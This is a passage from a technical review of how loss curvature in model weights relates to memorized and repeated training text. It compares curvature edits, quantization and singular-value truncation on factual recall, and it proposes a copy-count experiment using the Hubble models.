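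BalancedSubnet provides a second argument. It raised the 7B model's perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did, but it lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, only from 78.0% to 76.6%, while the curvature edit lowered it to 64.8%. When the prompt included the relevant article, accuracy was higher with the curvature edit (72.0%) than with BalancedSubnet (70.8%). The two edits therefore harm different abilities, which a single scale of fragility can't explain. BalancedSubnet's training specifically protects performance on ordinary text, so this isn't a comparison with random damage. Wang and Bagci limit their claims to short answers because the ranking of the edits was not stable on longer tasks, and they did not test verbatim recitation.

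### Common and rare facts

The TriviaQA results also distinguish recalling a fact from writing an answer, because the model was asked the same questions with and without the article in the prompt. The edited model kept 95% of its original accuracy with the article and 83% from memory. On PopQA, another test of factual knowledge, it kept 74%. On Relations, a set of facts grouped by type, such as countries and their capitals, it kept 86%.

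Within Relations, the change in accuracy varied widely by type of fact. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% relative to the original model, but accuracy on naming a country's largest city or a band's lead singer barely changed. Merullo and colleagues present this as evidence that the edit does less harm to more frequent facts.

But their ranking comes from Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), not from direct counts in the edited model's training data. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo and colleagues studied the first generation of OLMo models, which were trained on a different dataset. They tested whether one linear map could turn a model's internal representation of any subject into a representation of the matching object, such as each country's into its capital's. They scored each map by how often editing the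 subject's representation with it made the model give another chosen answer.

The linear map's scores rose with how often subjects and objects appeared together in the training data, with a correlation of 0.82. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, nearly perfect linear structure consistently formed once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times, compared with about 4,000 in the 1-billion-parameter model. Linear structure is therefore a reasonable rough guide to frequency, with exceptions. When given a few examples, the 7-billion-parameter model correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time, although the average pair appeared together only about 21 times. The linear map scored 44% on that relation.

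A more basic problem is that the ranking mixes how frequent facts are with how much machinery they share. A linear map that works for nearly every country is a mechanism that all those facts share. It should have high average curvature because many different inputs use it, even if each fact is fairly rare. The third view would therefore predict the same pattern as the first.

The answers to the largest-city questions are also famous place names, while the answers to the chief-executive questions are mostly obscure personal names. And because companies change their chief executives, training texts from different years give different answers. Both differences probably reduce the model's margin on chief executives. All three views already predicted that rare facts would be easier to lose than common ones, and the published ranking can't distinguish between their explanations.

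### Singular-value truncation and infrequent facts

An older result seems to suggest the opposite. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, replaced individual weight matrices in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with approximations that keep only the largest singular values. On CounterFact, a set of factual questions, the best such change to a single matrix raised accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0%. The largest gains came on facts whose subject and answer appear together in few of GPT-J's training documents.

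Removing weak components can make rare facts easier to retrieve. To find out why, Sharma and colleagues ran the model with only the components they normally delete. It tended to produce either a common word such as "the" or a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong language for a question about someone's mother tongue. They propose that the weak components interfere with a correct answer held in the stronger ones.

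This conflicts with the curvature edit less than it seems to. A singular value measures how strongly a matrix amplifies a direction, regardless of the data, while curvature depends on how much the model's predictions rely on that direction. A rare fact could use a direction that the matrix amplifies strongly but few texts activate. That direction would then rank high by singular value and low by curvature.

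The two studies also had different aims. Sharma and colleagues searched for the truncation that improved accuracy most in a model that initially got most answers wrong, so newly correct answers dominate their result. Merullo and colleagues chose an edit that suppressed recitation and measured what a more capable model lost. Gains on facts a model initially got wrong are weak evidence of how well it keeps rare facts it already answers correctly.

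Wang and Bagci make a similar criticism of a more recent compression study, which concluded that knowledge about obscure subjects was relatively safe. That study grouped facts by the popularity of the subject and didn't restrict the comparison to facts the intact model knew. In Wang and Bagci's own data, the frequency of the answer predicted whether a fact survived, but the frequency of the subject had no consistent effect of its own. For questions about capitals, the correlation between the capital's frequency and survival ranged from 0.48 to 0.70 when the country's frequency was held constant. The correlation between the country's frequency and survival ranged from −0.22 to 0.18 when the capital's frequency was held constant.

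### Rare facts under other kinds of damage

Even unedited models recall rare facts less reliably than common ones. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) relates factual recall to model size and topic frequency. The relevant question is therefore whether the curvature edit harms rare facts more than other damage to the model does.

Wang and Bagci counted how often answers appear in Dolma and tracked only facts that each model answered correctly before it was damaged. For capitals, the number of times a country and its capital appear together predicted whether the fact survived the damage in all eight models, with a median correlation of 0.42. For science questions, the correlation with the answer's frequency was 0.38. In a control task where the model only had to copy a code from its prompt, the correlation with the code's frequency was only 0.08. Frequency had an effect under all seven kinds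 of damage, including random noise, so the effect doesn't depend on an edit that targets low curvature.

Quantization, which stores a model's numbers with less precision, has a similar effect. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, reduced the activations of four models to four bits and tested each model on 2,000 factual questions. They counted how many of the other three models answered each question correctly, as a rough measure of how widely known the fact is. With the best settings, a model typically lost 43% to 51% of the correct answers that no other model gave, but only 6% to 9% of those that all the others gave. The contrast was smaller, at 43% and 19%, in Qwen3-1.7B, which answered the fewest questions correctly.

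They also replaced the quantization error in Llama-3.2-3B with random noise of the same overall strength, using a harsher setting. Perplexity was almost the same, at 8.94 with noise and 8.84 with quantization. But of the 777 questions the original model answered correctly, the model with noise got 506 wrong and the quantized model got 227 wrong. In both cases widely known facts survived best. Matching two edits on perplexity, as Merullo and colleagues approximately did, therefore doesn't ensure that both edits damage factual memory equally.

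The overall losses suggest that the curvature edit isn't unusually harmful to factual recall. It raised perplexity by 20% and reduced accuracy on the three closed-book tests by 14% to 26%. In the quantization experiments, settings tuned for low perplexity raised perplexity by 6% to 16% and reduced closed-book accuracy by 10% to 23%. The ratio of accuracy loss to perplexity increase is roughly similar, though the models and test texts differ. Most of the edit's effect on rare facts could therefore be the same as that of any moderate damage to the model.

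A fact's margin over the best wrong answer only weakly predicts whether it survives compression. Wang and Bagci found a correlation of 0.09 to 0.13, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for the fact's survival under random damage. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that the tested model's confidence in its answer likewise added little, while each additional model that could recall the fact roughly halved the odds of losing it. They suggest that the number of models that can recall a fact reflects how robustly a model stores it.

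These results limit the margin explanation for facts but don't rule it out for recited text. Both measures compare or score whole answers, while recitation depends on the margin over the closest competing token at every position. An answer can also seem secure in one prompt but depend on a connection that breaks easily. If so, confidence before the edit isn't enough to correct for how firmly a text is stored, and how well the text survives random damage may be a better guide.

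### Why small models miss rare skills

A theory of learning gives a reason to expect rare skills near the bottom of the spectrum. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, analyze a linear network that must learn many tasks with a limited number of internal features. If task $k$ has frequency $\pi_k$ and its $j$-th feature has strength $\lambda_{k,j}$, the value of that feature is

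$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j} .$$

The best network with room for $n$ features keeps the $n$ with the highest values. The expression has the same form as the copy-count formula.

Suppose a common task makes up 10% of the data and a rare one 0.5%, and successive features in each task have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying strength by the task's share of the data gives the common task's first four features values of 0.1, 0.025, 0.011 and 0.006. The rare task's first feature ranks fifth, with a value of 0.005. A network with room for four features therefore learns nothing about the rare task, however long it trains. In a network with room for five, deleting the least valuable feature removes the rare task completely and leaves the common one unchanged.

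In this simple setting, removing the lowest-ranked features turns a large network into the best smaller one. If the curvature edit does something similar, it should remove roughly the facts that a smaller model would never have learned. The paper doesn't draw this conclusion, since it studies learning and not edits to finished models, but the prediction would be easy to check.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues tested the theory by training OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on Dolma and adding artificial tasks at controlled frequencies. Larger models learned rarer tasks. In small models, updates from other text erased what the model had learned from a rare task before the next examples of that task arrived. Models also learned a task less well when the same total number of examples came in larger, less frequent groups.

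In the neurons most involved in one of these tasks, the average similarity between the direction that improved the task and the gradient from ordinary text was 0.10 in a 20-million-parameter model and almost exactly zero in a 1-billion-parameter model. This could mean that larger models store rare skills in directions that other text hardly uses, where average curvature would be low and an edit could remove those skills cleanly. But as with the alignments in the Pythia models, an average near zero doesn't prove that the directions are unused.

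The artificial tasks consisted of many different examples of one rule, and the larger models could apply the rule to examples they hadn't seen. The tasks are therefore more like facts stated in varied wording than exact copies of a license. Extra copies of a license add frequency but no new examples, and these experiments don't show whether that kind of frequency protects a text in the same way.

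## Controlled experiments on which data contribute to high curvature

The language-model experiments do not establish how often each memorized text occurred in training or how much K-FAC distorts the ranking of weight directions. Bernstein and colleagues avoided both problems by inserting the data to be memorized into the training sets of networks small enough that each layer's Fisher matrix could be computed exactly. None of their experiments varied the number of copies, but in one they trained a network on a limited set of tasks that recur constantly, which is the closest published substitute for heavy repetition.

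### Random images and wrong labels

The first experiments used ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten classes. The team added 500 images of random noise, equal to 1% of the set, and gave each a random label, so the network could classify them correctly only by memorizing them. Training ran for 200 passes through the data, until the network classified every training image as labeled. The network saw every image 200 times, so each noise image's share of the data remained about one in 50,000.

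The team then rebuilt one layer at a time from only its highest-curvature directions. With about 45 directions kept in the first layer, the network had nearly full accuracy on ordinary images but gave fewer than 30% of the noise images their trained labels. The first layer of a standard ResNet-20 has 432 weights, so this edit discards about nine tenths of the directions. Guessing would get 10% of the noise images right, so some memorization probably remained.

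In the last layer, by contrast, accuracy on noise images and on ordinary images rose together as the team restored directions, and the top 5% or so of directions carried nearly all the useful information. By this stage the network represents both kinds of image in much the same way. The same memory can therefore depend on low-curvature weights in one layer and on high-curvature weights in another. If language models are similar, a repeated passage's place in the curvature spectrum varies by layer and has to be reported for each one.

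In a second experiment, the team gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 images a wrong label. Each of these images still had a correct label that the network could predict. When the first layer kept only its top directions, the network gave many of the mislabeled images their true labels, at a rate well above chance.

When the team edited the third-to-last layer using a Fisher matrix averaged over correctly labeled images only, ordinary accuracy recovered before the memorized wrong answers did. When the average also included mislabeled images, the two recovered at more similar rates. When the team edited all layers together, only the matrix from correctly labeled images still separated the correct answers from the memorized wrong ones.

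The mislabeled images make up a tenth of the data, though they are not copies of one another. That share is apparently enough to raise the curvature along some of the directions that their wrong answers depend on. This supports the premise behind the copy-count formula, that memorized content can reach high curvature if it has a large enough share of the average.

The paper's linear model gives a rough idea of when deletion helps. Besides its informative features, each sample has $d$ random features that act as a barcode, and the model can use them to fit wrong labels. If $n$ is again the number of samples minus the number of informative features, deleting the barcode weights after training reduces the squared error on new, correctly labeled data by

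$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-d-1} ,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of the label noise. With $d$ = 500, the reduction is about $\sigma^2$ for $n$ = 1,000 but only 5% of that for $n$ = 10,000. Copying every sample ten times would not have the same effect as collecting ten times as many, because a least-squares fit does not change when every sample counts ten times. As in the copy-count formula, only unequal repetition matters.

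### Contribution to curvature and dependence on it

To see which images supply the curvature of each direction, Bernstein and colleagues used the participation ratio, which measures how widely a direction's curvature is shared among samples. They also computed a version for each group of images:

$$\Psi_{\text{group}} = \frac{\left(\sum_{i \in \text{group}} c_i\right)^2}{n \sum_i c_i^2} .$$

The numerator counts only the group's contributions, while the denominator counts everyone's.

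In the first layer of the network with noise images, the overall ratio fell about tenfold from the top of the spectrum to the bottom. Ordinary images dominated the top directions and noise images contributed mainly at the bottom, as the dilution argument predicts. In the network with wrong labels, however, mislabeled and correctly labeled images contributed in the same proportion throughout the spectrum.

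The difference makes sense, because a mislabeled photograph of a cat activates the first layer in the same way as other photographs, and the Fisher matrix does not use the training labels. But editing that same layer made the network stop predicting many of the wrong labels. The curvature that an example adds to a direction is therefore a poor guide to how much the memorized answer depends on that direction.

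This matters for facts and near-duplicates. A sentence that names an obscure chief executive could contribute across the whole spectrum in the same pattern as ordinary text, even if the name itself depends on low-curvature weights.

The team also computed the Fisher matrix of a single image, deleted its top directions and measured how much accuracy fell on other images. Deleting nine directions of a noise image lowered accuracy across the noise images from 100% to 75.6%. Accuracy on ordinary training images stayed at 100%, and accuracy on unseen images fell only from 84.3% to 83.4%. Deleting nine directions of an ordinary image left accuracy on the noise images at 99.9%.

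So the noise images share directions, even though their labels are unrelated. This counts against the assumption that memorized samples use nearly orthogonal directions. All noise probably activates similar filters, since it lacks the edges and shapes of real photographs. By the overlap formula from the first view, even a modest overlap of $r$ = 0.1 between the gradients of 500 noise images gives their shared direction about 51 times the curvature of a single image. Random canaries in a language model may overlap in the same way, so a large group of them could move up the spectrum together even if each occurs only once.

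### Tasks that recur throughout training

The most relevant experiment concerns in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its input. Bernstein and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences of 20 pairs $(x, y)$. Each $x$ is a list of five numbers, and

$$y = w^\top x ,$$

where $w$ is another list of five numbers that stays fixed within a sequence. This hidden list is the task. The network never sees $w$ and must infer it from the earlier pairs to predict the next $y$. In training, every sequence used one of $M$ fixed tasks with new values of $x$.

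A network can make good predictions in two ways. It can use a general method, treating each pair as an equation and solving for $w$, which takes five pairs, or it can memorize the $M$ tasks and recognize which one is in use. Suppose there are only two training tasks, $w$ = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and $w$ = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). If the first pair is $x$ = (3, 5, 2, 1, 4) and $y$ = 3, a network that has memorized both tasks can identify the first task from this pair alone, while a network that uses the general method has one equation for five unknowns. Memorization therefore gives smaller errors early in each sequence, but it fails on new tasks.

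When $M$ was small, the network's predictions on new tasks improved at first and then got worse as it memorized the training tasks. The team took the final network and restricted one component at a time to its high-curvature directions. Restricting the MLP in the second of three transformer blocks made predictions worse on the memorized tasks and better on new ones, recovering about half of what the network had lost on new tasks since its best point in training. The same edit to any of the other five attention and MLP components made predictions worse on both kinds of task.

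The general method was therefore still present in the final network, but the memorized tasks interfered with it. More importantly for repeated text, the memory depended on low-curvature directions even though each task recurred throughout training. With 20 tasks, each would supply 5% of the data, or 50,000 sequences in a million, which is far more than any web passage does. Dividing by the size of the dataset cannot explain why such a memory looks flat, because each task's share would be one in 20 rather than one in a million.

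This counts against the idea that a large share of the data is enough to protect a memory from the edit, but it does not refute the copy-count formula. Every sequence can use the general method, but only a fraction $1/M$ of them use the details of any one task. At equal curvature per sequence, the general directions would still have 20 times the average curvature of those for any one task. A mechanism that recognizes which memorized task is in use would be harder to explain. Every training sequence could use it, so the formula predicts that it has high curvature, at least if the average covers the training tasks.

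The paper does not give $M$ or specify whether the team averaged the Fisher matrix over training tasks or new ones. The second omission is the main reason for caution about the result. If the team used only new tasks, the memorized tasks did not contribute to the average, and the low curvature of their directions would not be evidence about repetition.

Saturation is an unlikely explanation here because regression networks normally train with a squared loss, where the factor $p(1-p)$ does not apply. The evidence for the third view is mixed. The numbers in a memorized task look just like those in a new one, yet the edit separated the two in one MLP. It did not separate them in the other components, which is closer to what we would expect from entanglement.

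A recurring task also differs from a repeated text because every sequence contains new numbers. No sequence occurs twice, and what the network memorizes has to work for any $x$. A recurring task is therefore closer to a fact stated in many wordings than to a license with identical copies, as are the artificial tasks that Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues added to Dolma. The gradients of two sequences from one task may also overlap much less than those of two exact copies. In addition, every training sequence here comes from a recurring task, while repeated text on the web appears among billions of passages that occur once.

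### What a sample of 20 million tokens can contain

The curvature of the loss depends on which text the loss covers in large models as well as small ones. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) fine-tuned OLMo-2 7B on mixtures of web text and specialized data. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the loss on web text was about ten times as sharp as the loss on other tasks. The sample used to compute a published spectrum therefore matters a great deal.

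Merullo and colleagues averaged loss curvature over about 20 million tokens from "Dolmino/OLMo mixtures", without giving the proportions. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 7B model was trained on 4.05 trillion tokens, of which 3.90 trillion came from the main mixture and the rest from Dolmino, a smaller mixture used in the final stage. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) gives a rounded figure of 4 trillion tokens from the main mixture, in a single pass, for both the 1B and 7B models.

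A random sample of 20 million tokens from 4 trillion contains one token in 200,000, so a passage with $m$ copies should appear in the sample $m/200{,}000$ times on average. The chance that the passage doesn't appear at all is about $e^{-m/200{,}000}$.

| Copies in 4 trillion tokens | Expected appearances in the sample | Chance of no appearance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.000005 | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 99.5% |
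| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 200,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 4,000,000 | 20 | almost zero |

Uncertainty about the mixture matters less than one might expect. Dolmino's source pool holds about 843 billion tokens. If the whole sample came from this pool at random, a passage would need roughly 42,000 copies in the pool to appear once in the sample. Most of the pool is web text from the main mixture, filtered to about a fifth of its original size. A passage with 200,000 copies in the main mixture would have about 40,000 in the pool if the filter treated it like average web text. Boilerplate may well have fewer copies left, because the filter selects for quality.

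The published spectrum therefore barely tests the view that copies add up at moderate copy counts. A passage with 1,000 copies is missing from 199 samples in 200. In the remaining one it appears once and counts for about 200 times its true share. The estimate is right on average, but one sample usually can't distinguish 1,000 copies from a single copy, since both contribute nothing. But the sample would catch any passage frequent enough to reach the top in the earlier example. That example required one passage in 10,000, or 4 million copies of a 100-token passage in this corpus, which should appear about 20 times in the sample.

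The sample also can't be used to test saturation. A passage missing from the sample adds no curvature whether or not the model is certain of it, so the low curvature results from the sampling and not from the model's confidence. To test saturation, the researcher has to include the passage in the data used for the average.

The third view fares better because it attributes a passage's high-curvature directions to other text. Twenty million tokens include plenty of ordinary prose, so for nearly every memorized passage, the published spectrum ranks weight directions by how much other text uses them. This makes it close to a pure measure of resemblance. It doesn't show that resemblance determines where a memory is stored, since the spectrum would have this property even if the first view were correct for the full corpus.

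SlimPajama contains more than 25,000 altered versions of each heavily repeated sequence. If such near-duplicates were equally common in the OLMo data, a sample of 20 million tokens would contain roughly one version of each such sequence. The shared template could then leave a trace in the spectrum even though the exact passage almost never appears.

The number of copies also depends on which corpus is searched. Merullo and colleagues took their memorized passages from Dolma, but Walsh and colleagues report that over 95% of OLMo 2's main mixture is web data, mostly from a different collection, DCLM-Baseline. They took papers, encyclopedia articles and mathematical material from Dolma. The number of copies in Dolma may therefore be a poor estimate of how often OLMo 2 was trained on a web passage.

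### Duplicates and curvature in the inputs

Several studies of images come closer to the question in that they examine duplicates or deliberately create them. But they hold the weights fixed and measure how the loss or the output changes when the image changes. This sensitivity to the image can differ widely from curvature in the weights, as a simple example shows.

Take a classifier with one weight $w$, one input $x$ and a margin $z = wx$. The curvature of its loss is

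$$p(1-p)\,w^2 \;\text{ in the input}, \qquad p(1-p)\,x^2 \;\text{ in the weight} .$$

If $w = 10$ and $x = 0.1$, the margin is 1 and $p$ is about 0.73. The curvature is then 19.7 in the input but only 0.002 in the weight. Swapping the values of $w$ and $x$ swaps the two curvatures but leaves the prediction unchanged. Merullo and colleagues say in a footnote that the distinction between input and weight curvature isn't important for their point that individual memorized examples are sharp. That seems fair for their purpose, but the distinction is essential for locating a repeated text in the weights.

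The oldest of these studies, by Garg and colleagues, first appeared in 2023. They ranked training images by input curvature, averaged over training, and found many duplicates at the top. In a network without weight decay, 36 of the 60 highest-ranked images in CIFAR-100 belonged to duplicate pairs with different labels, as did 45 of the top 100 in ImageNet. For example, the same picture might be labeled "girl" in one copy and "baby" in the other. Many duplicates with matching labels did not have unusually high curvature.

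These images seem to have high curvature because their labels conflict, not because the images are repeated. A network can't do better than even odds on two identical images with different labels, whereas a second copy with the same label makes its prediction more confident. This fits saturation and resembles the case of contracts that are identical except for the client's name. However, the factor $p(1-p)$ appears in both kinds of curvature, so the result is better evidence about the network's confidence than about where it stores the image.

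The best-controlled study of copy counts uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. In *From Modes to Memories*, López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026) trained one on CIFAR-10 with 64 repeated images, eight at each of eight copy counts from 2 to 800. They ran the denoiser repeatedly on its own output at a fixed noise level. If the output stays close to the original image, the model retains the image at that level. The highest noise level at which this happens is the image's critical scale. The critical scale measures the width of the region around an image from which the denoiser returns to that image, so it describes image space rather than the curvature of the loss in the weights.

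The median critical scale was 0.137 for images outside the training set, 0.142 for training images with one copy, and between 1.04 and 1.43 for groups with at least eight copies. In a model trained without the duplicates, the same images had medians of only 0.12 to 0.27, so repetition caused the increase. Nearly all of the increase came within the first eight copies. From 8 to 800 copies, the critical scale rose by a factor of 1.38.

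The paper's theory predicts such a slow rise. For an ideal denoiser and an image that makes up a small share $\theta$ of the data, with its only neighbor at distance $\delta$, the critical scale is approximately

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2\log(1/\theta)}} .$$

This formula gives an increase of about 1.4 between 8 and 800 copies, the counts used in the experiment. Doubling the distance doubles the critical scale, while doubling the copies adds only a few percent. In a further test, the method needed fewer copies to detect unusual images. One copy was enough for colored handwritten digits, while ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures needed eight.

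This experiment doesn't support the second and third views, even though the effect of copies levels off and resemblance to other data matters more. The slow growth comes from competition between neighboring images for the denoiser's output, which doesn't involve $p(1-p)$ and would occur even for an ideal denoiser with no weights. The experiment shows that more copies need not produce proportionally stronger memory, but not how much curvature they add to a weight direction.

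Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, measured the curvature of the loss itself, again with respect to the inputs. Averaged over the training images, curvature rose as the model began to reproduce them. But an individual image's curvature didn't predict its "copy count", which here means how often the image appears among the model's outputs, not in the training data. The study did not vary duplication, so it provides no direct evidence about duplicates. It does show that a measure can track memorization for a whole model and still fail to rank individual examples.

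High input curvature can also arise without memorization. In *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*, Kim and Lee (2026) studied the curvature of the image probabilities learned by Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. A plain black background had high curvature because its pixels hardly vary. They therefore subtracted the curvature of a less closely fitted model, such as the same network earlier in training, which located the copied regions more accurately. Boilerplate may present a similar problem, since a fixed legal phrase leaves little room for variation even if the model has not memorized the document.

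A more basic problem is that each of these measures is computed for one image at a time. Memorization can make the loss sharper around a single image, but the three views disagree about what happens in the weights after averaging over millions of examples. An input measure doesn't include the share $m/N$ or the overlap between different texts' weight gradients, so even a perfect plot of input curvature against copy count would not show where repeated text sits in the weight spectrum.

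### Fine-tuning and curvature in the weights

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* measures curvature in a language model's weights while varying how much of the training data comes from a narrow source. The study fine-tuned Pythia-70M on mixtures with different concentrations, meaning different proportions of fine-tuning data to pretraining data. Training then continued on pretraining data, which tends to erase what the model learned in fine-tuning.

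For each step $d$ of this later training, the study split the change in the fine-tuning loss into two parts:

$$\Delta L \approx g^\top d + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d^\top H d .$$

The first term uses the gradient $g$ of the fine-tuning loss and measures whether the two kinds of data pull the weights in opposite directions. The second uses the Hessian $H$ of the same loss and measures curvature along the step. As concentration increased, the curvature term became more important and the curvature along these steps rose steadily. Ordinary text could therefore erase the fine-tuned behavior even when the two gradients didn't conflict.

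This counts against a simple version of saturation, which predicts that a text's own curvature falls as its share of training grows. It agrees better with Eichin and colleagues' finding that the loss on heavily repeated passages is especially sensitive to changes in the weights. However, concentration is a share of the training data, not a count of copies. Raising it also leaves less pretraining text in fine-tuning, so the model may drift further from weights that suit both kinds of text. As later training erases the behavior, the model also becomes less certain, which can itself increase curvature.

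The Hessian here also covers only the fine-tuning data, so the result concerns the curvature per example, $k$, not the average over a corpus. It measures $k$ only in the directions in which ordinary text pushes the weights. If $k$ in those directions rises with a text's share of the data, the text's contribution to the averaged curvature there would grow faster than its number of copies. In directions that only the repeated text uses, saturation could still limit its curvature.

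## An experiment that would separate the three views

Nobody seems to have plotted copy count against place in the curvature spectrum. The closest available measurement comes from models that predict whether a user will click on an advertisement. In these models each feature value, such as one type of device, has its own block of weights, so frequency and curvature are easy to compare. *Helen* (2024) reports a correlation above 0.8 between the largest curvature within a block and the feature's frequency on three public datasets. This supports the view that copies add up. But clicks are hard to predict, so the model's predictions are rarely certain and saturation is unlikely to appear.

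*How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto, 2026) derives a similar result for linear networks that classify with a squared loss. The largest curvature in these networks depends directly on the share of samples in the most common class. A squared loss also rules out saturation.

A study of image generators bears more directly on where repeated examples are stored. In *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained LoRAs, small add-ons to a model's weight matrices, on data that included 50 images repeated 50 times each. They split each add-on into components and measured how well each aligned with the strongest directions of the original weights. An add-on with only the well-aligned components reproduced the repeated images no more than the original model did, while one with only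 the poorly aligned components still reproduced them. In a further test with up to 100 repetitions, weakening the poorly aligned components reduced copying at every level of repetition.

In one of these experiments, the repeated images made up about three quarters of the training data, yet the network's memory of them stayed out of the main directions. The test couldn't have supported the view that copies add up, so this result doesn't count against it. The directions were ranked using the original weights, which were trained without the repeated images, so adding copies couldn't have moved an image up the ranking. The ranking also used singular values instead of curvature.

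### The Hubble models

The Hubble models, a set of open language models that Wei and colleagues built to study memorization, would allow a direct test. The eight main models cover every combination of 1 or 8 billion parameters, 100 or 500 billion training tokens, and a standard or perturbed corpus. The perturbed corpus is the standard one with extra texts inserted between documents, including book passages, Wikipedia passages, biographies, chats and test questions.

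The team randomly assigned these texts to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, though some smaller sets skip levels. They also removed existing matches from the corpus, so the copy counts should be nearly exact. Web text with many copies differs from other text in many ways, but random assignment means that a Hubble passage with 256 copies is on average no simpler or more ordinary than one with none.

The insertions total 79.9 million tokens in 818,000 training sequences, or about 100 tokens per insertion. They make up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger. The published ratios between the groups imply roughly 1,600 texts with 256 copies, 3,200 with 64 and 8,000 with 16, which is plenty for a statistical comparison.

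The table below shows how memory grows with the number of copies in the models trained on 500 billion tokens. Each score is the probability that the model has a lower loss on a text with that many copies than on a held-out text of the same kind, so 0.5 means no detectable memory. The book passages come from rarely downloaded books.

| Model and text | 1 copy | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
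| 8B perturbed, book passages | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.0 |
| 8B perturbed, biographies | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1B perturbed, book passages | 0.52 | 0.504 | 0.552 | 0.73 | 0.999 |
| 1B perturbed, biographies | 0.506 | 0.557 | 0.696 | 0.928 | 1.0 |
| 8B standard, book passages | 0.522 | 0.486 | 0.495 | 0.54 | 0.545 |

The copy counts produce results from barely detectable memory to perfect separation, the range needed to see whether curvature levels off once the model has learned a text. The last row indicates how much noise to expect, since the standard model never saw any of these passages but its scores still differ from 0.5 by up to 0.045.

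Corpus dilution appears on nearly all tasks. The final 1B model had not retained the insertions when they all came in the first quarter of training, but it memorized more when they all came in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. Loss is a more sensitive measure than recitation. For Wikipedia passages in the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies lowered the loss detectably, while verbatim continuation began to improve only at 16 copies.

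### Splitting a text's curvature into two parts

Merullo and colleagues' sample of 20 million tokens would be almost useless for the inserted texts. It would hold one token in 5,000 of the smaller corpus, so a passage with 256 copies would appear in it only 0.05 times on average. But sampling is only necessary for ordinary text. For an inserted text, the researcher knows the wording and the number of copies, and can calculate its contribution directly:

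1. Run a perturbed model over about 20 million tokens of the standard corpus and find the K-FAC components of each MLP matrix. Measure the curvature of ordinary text along each component directly, as EK-FAC does. Call these values $\lambda_i$.
2. Run the model on each inserted text separately, and find the direction $v$ along which that text's own curvature is highest. Call this curvature $k$.
3. Calculate $e_i$, the share of $v$'s squared length that lies along component $i$.
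4. Add the text's contribution with its true weight, $m/N$, where $N$ is the number of passages of that length in the corpus.

The averaged curvature along the text's own direction is then approximately

$$v^\top F v \approx \sum_i e_i \lambda_i + \frac{m}{N}\,k .$$

The sum is the background, the curvature that other text already supplies in that direction. The second term is the curvature that the copies add. Comparing the total with the $\lambda_i$ gives the text's place in the spectrum, but the two terms are more informative separately. The view that resemblance decides that place mainly concerns the background, while the other two views disagree about how $k$ depends on $m$.

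*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) shows that step 3 is practical in large models, though for a different purpose. It takes steering vectors, which change a model's behavior when added to its internal activations, and plots how their squared length is distributed over the curvature spectrum in two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. It divides each curvature value by the model's average to make models comparable. The Hubble test would need the same correction when comparing the 1B and 8B models.

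Memory shouldn't be an obstacle either. *CrispEdit* (2026), a method for editing a model's knowledge, projects gradients using only the eigenvectors of the two small K-FAC matrices. For an MLP matrix in the 1B Hubble model, those two matrices have 71 million entries in total. The distinct inserted texts total about 4 million tokens if texts at each level have similar lengths.

In step 2, one random draw per token usually misses the rival tokens that supply most of a well-learned text's curvature, and this sampling error could be mistaken for saturation. Bernstein and colleagues avoided the problem in their image classifiers by summing over all ten classes, weighted by probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would take less computation to draw rivals more often than the model predicts them, and reduce their weight to compensate, than to sum over every token.

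### What each view predicts

In the earlier examples, each copy had a curvature of 100, and ordinary prose had a background of 0.006 along its own direction. The smaller Hubble corpus contains about a billion passages of 100 tokens, so one copy adds 0.0000001 to the average and 256 copies add 0.0000256, if $k$ stays constant. For ordinary prose, going from 1 to 256 copies would raise the total by only 0.4%, too little to detect. But if copies add up, their own contribution would rise 256-fold, or about 26-fold if $k$ fell to a tenth as the model learned the text.

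Random identifiers would make the clearest test of these two possibilities, because they have little background to hide the copies' contribution.

| Measurement | Copies add up | Well-learned text saturates | Resemblance decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place in the spectrum, from 1 to 256 copies | Rises for all text | Rises, then levels off once the model has learned the text | Hardly changes |
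| Curvature per copy, $k$ | Constant | Falls as the model learns the text | No clear prediction |
| Different kinds of text, same number of copies | Similar places | Lower for text the model predicts more confidently | Ordinary prose well above random identifiers |
| Same number of copies, corpus five times larger | Copies' contribution falls to a fifth | Falls by less than that for learned text | Hardly changes |
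| Same number of copies, early or late in training | Same place | Forgotten early text above well-learned late text | Same place |
| Components whose removal erases the memory | Higher in the spectrum with more copies | Low at every copy count | Depends on the kind of text |

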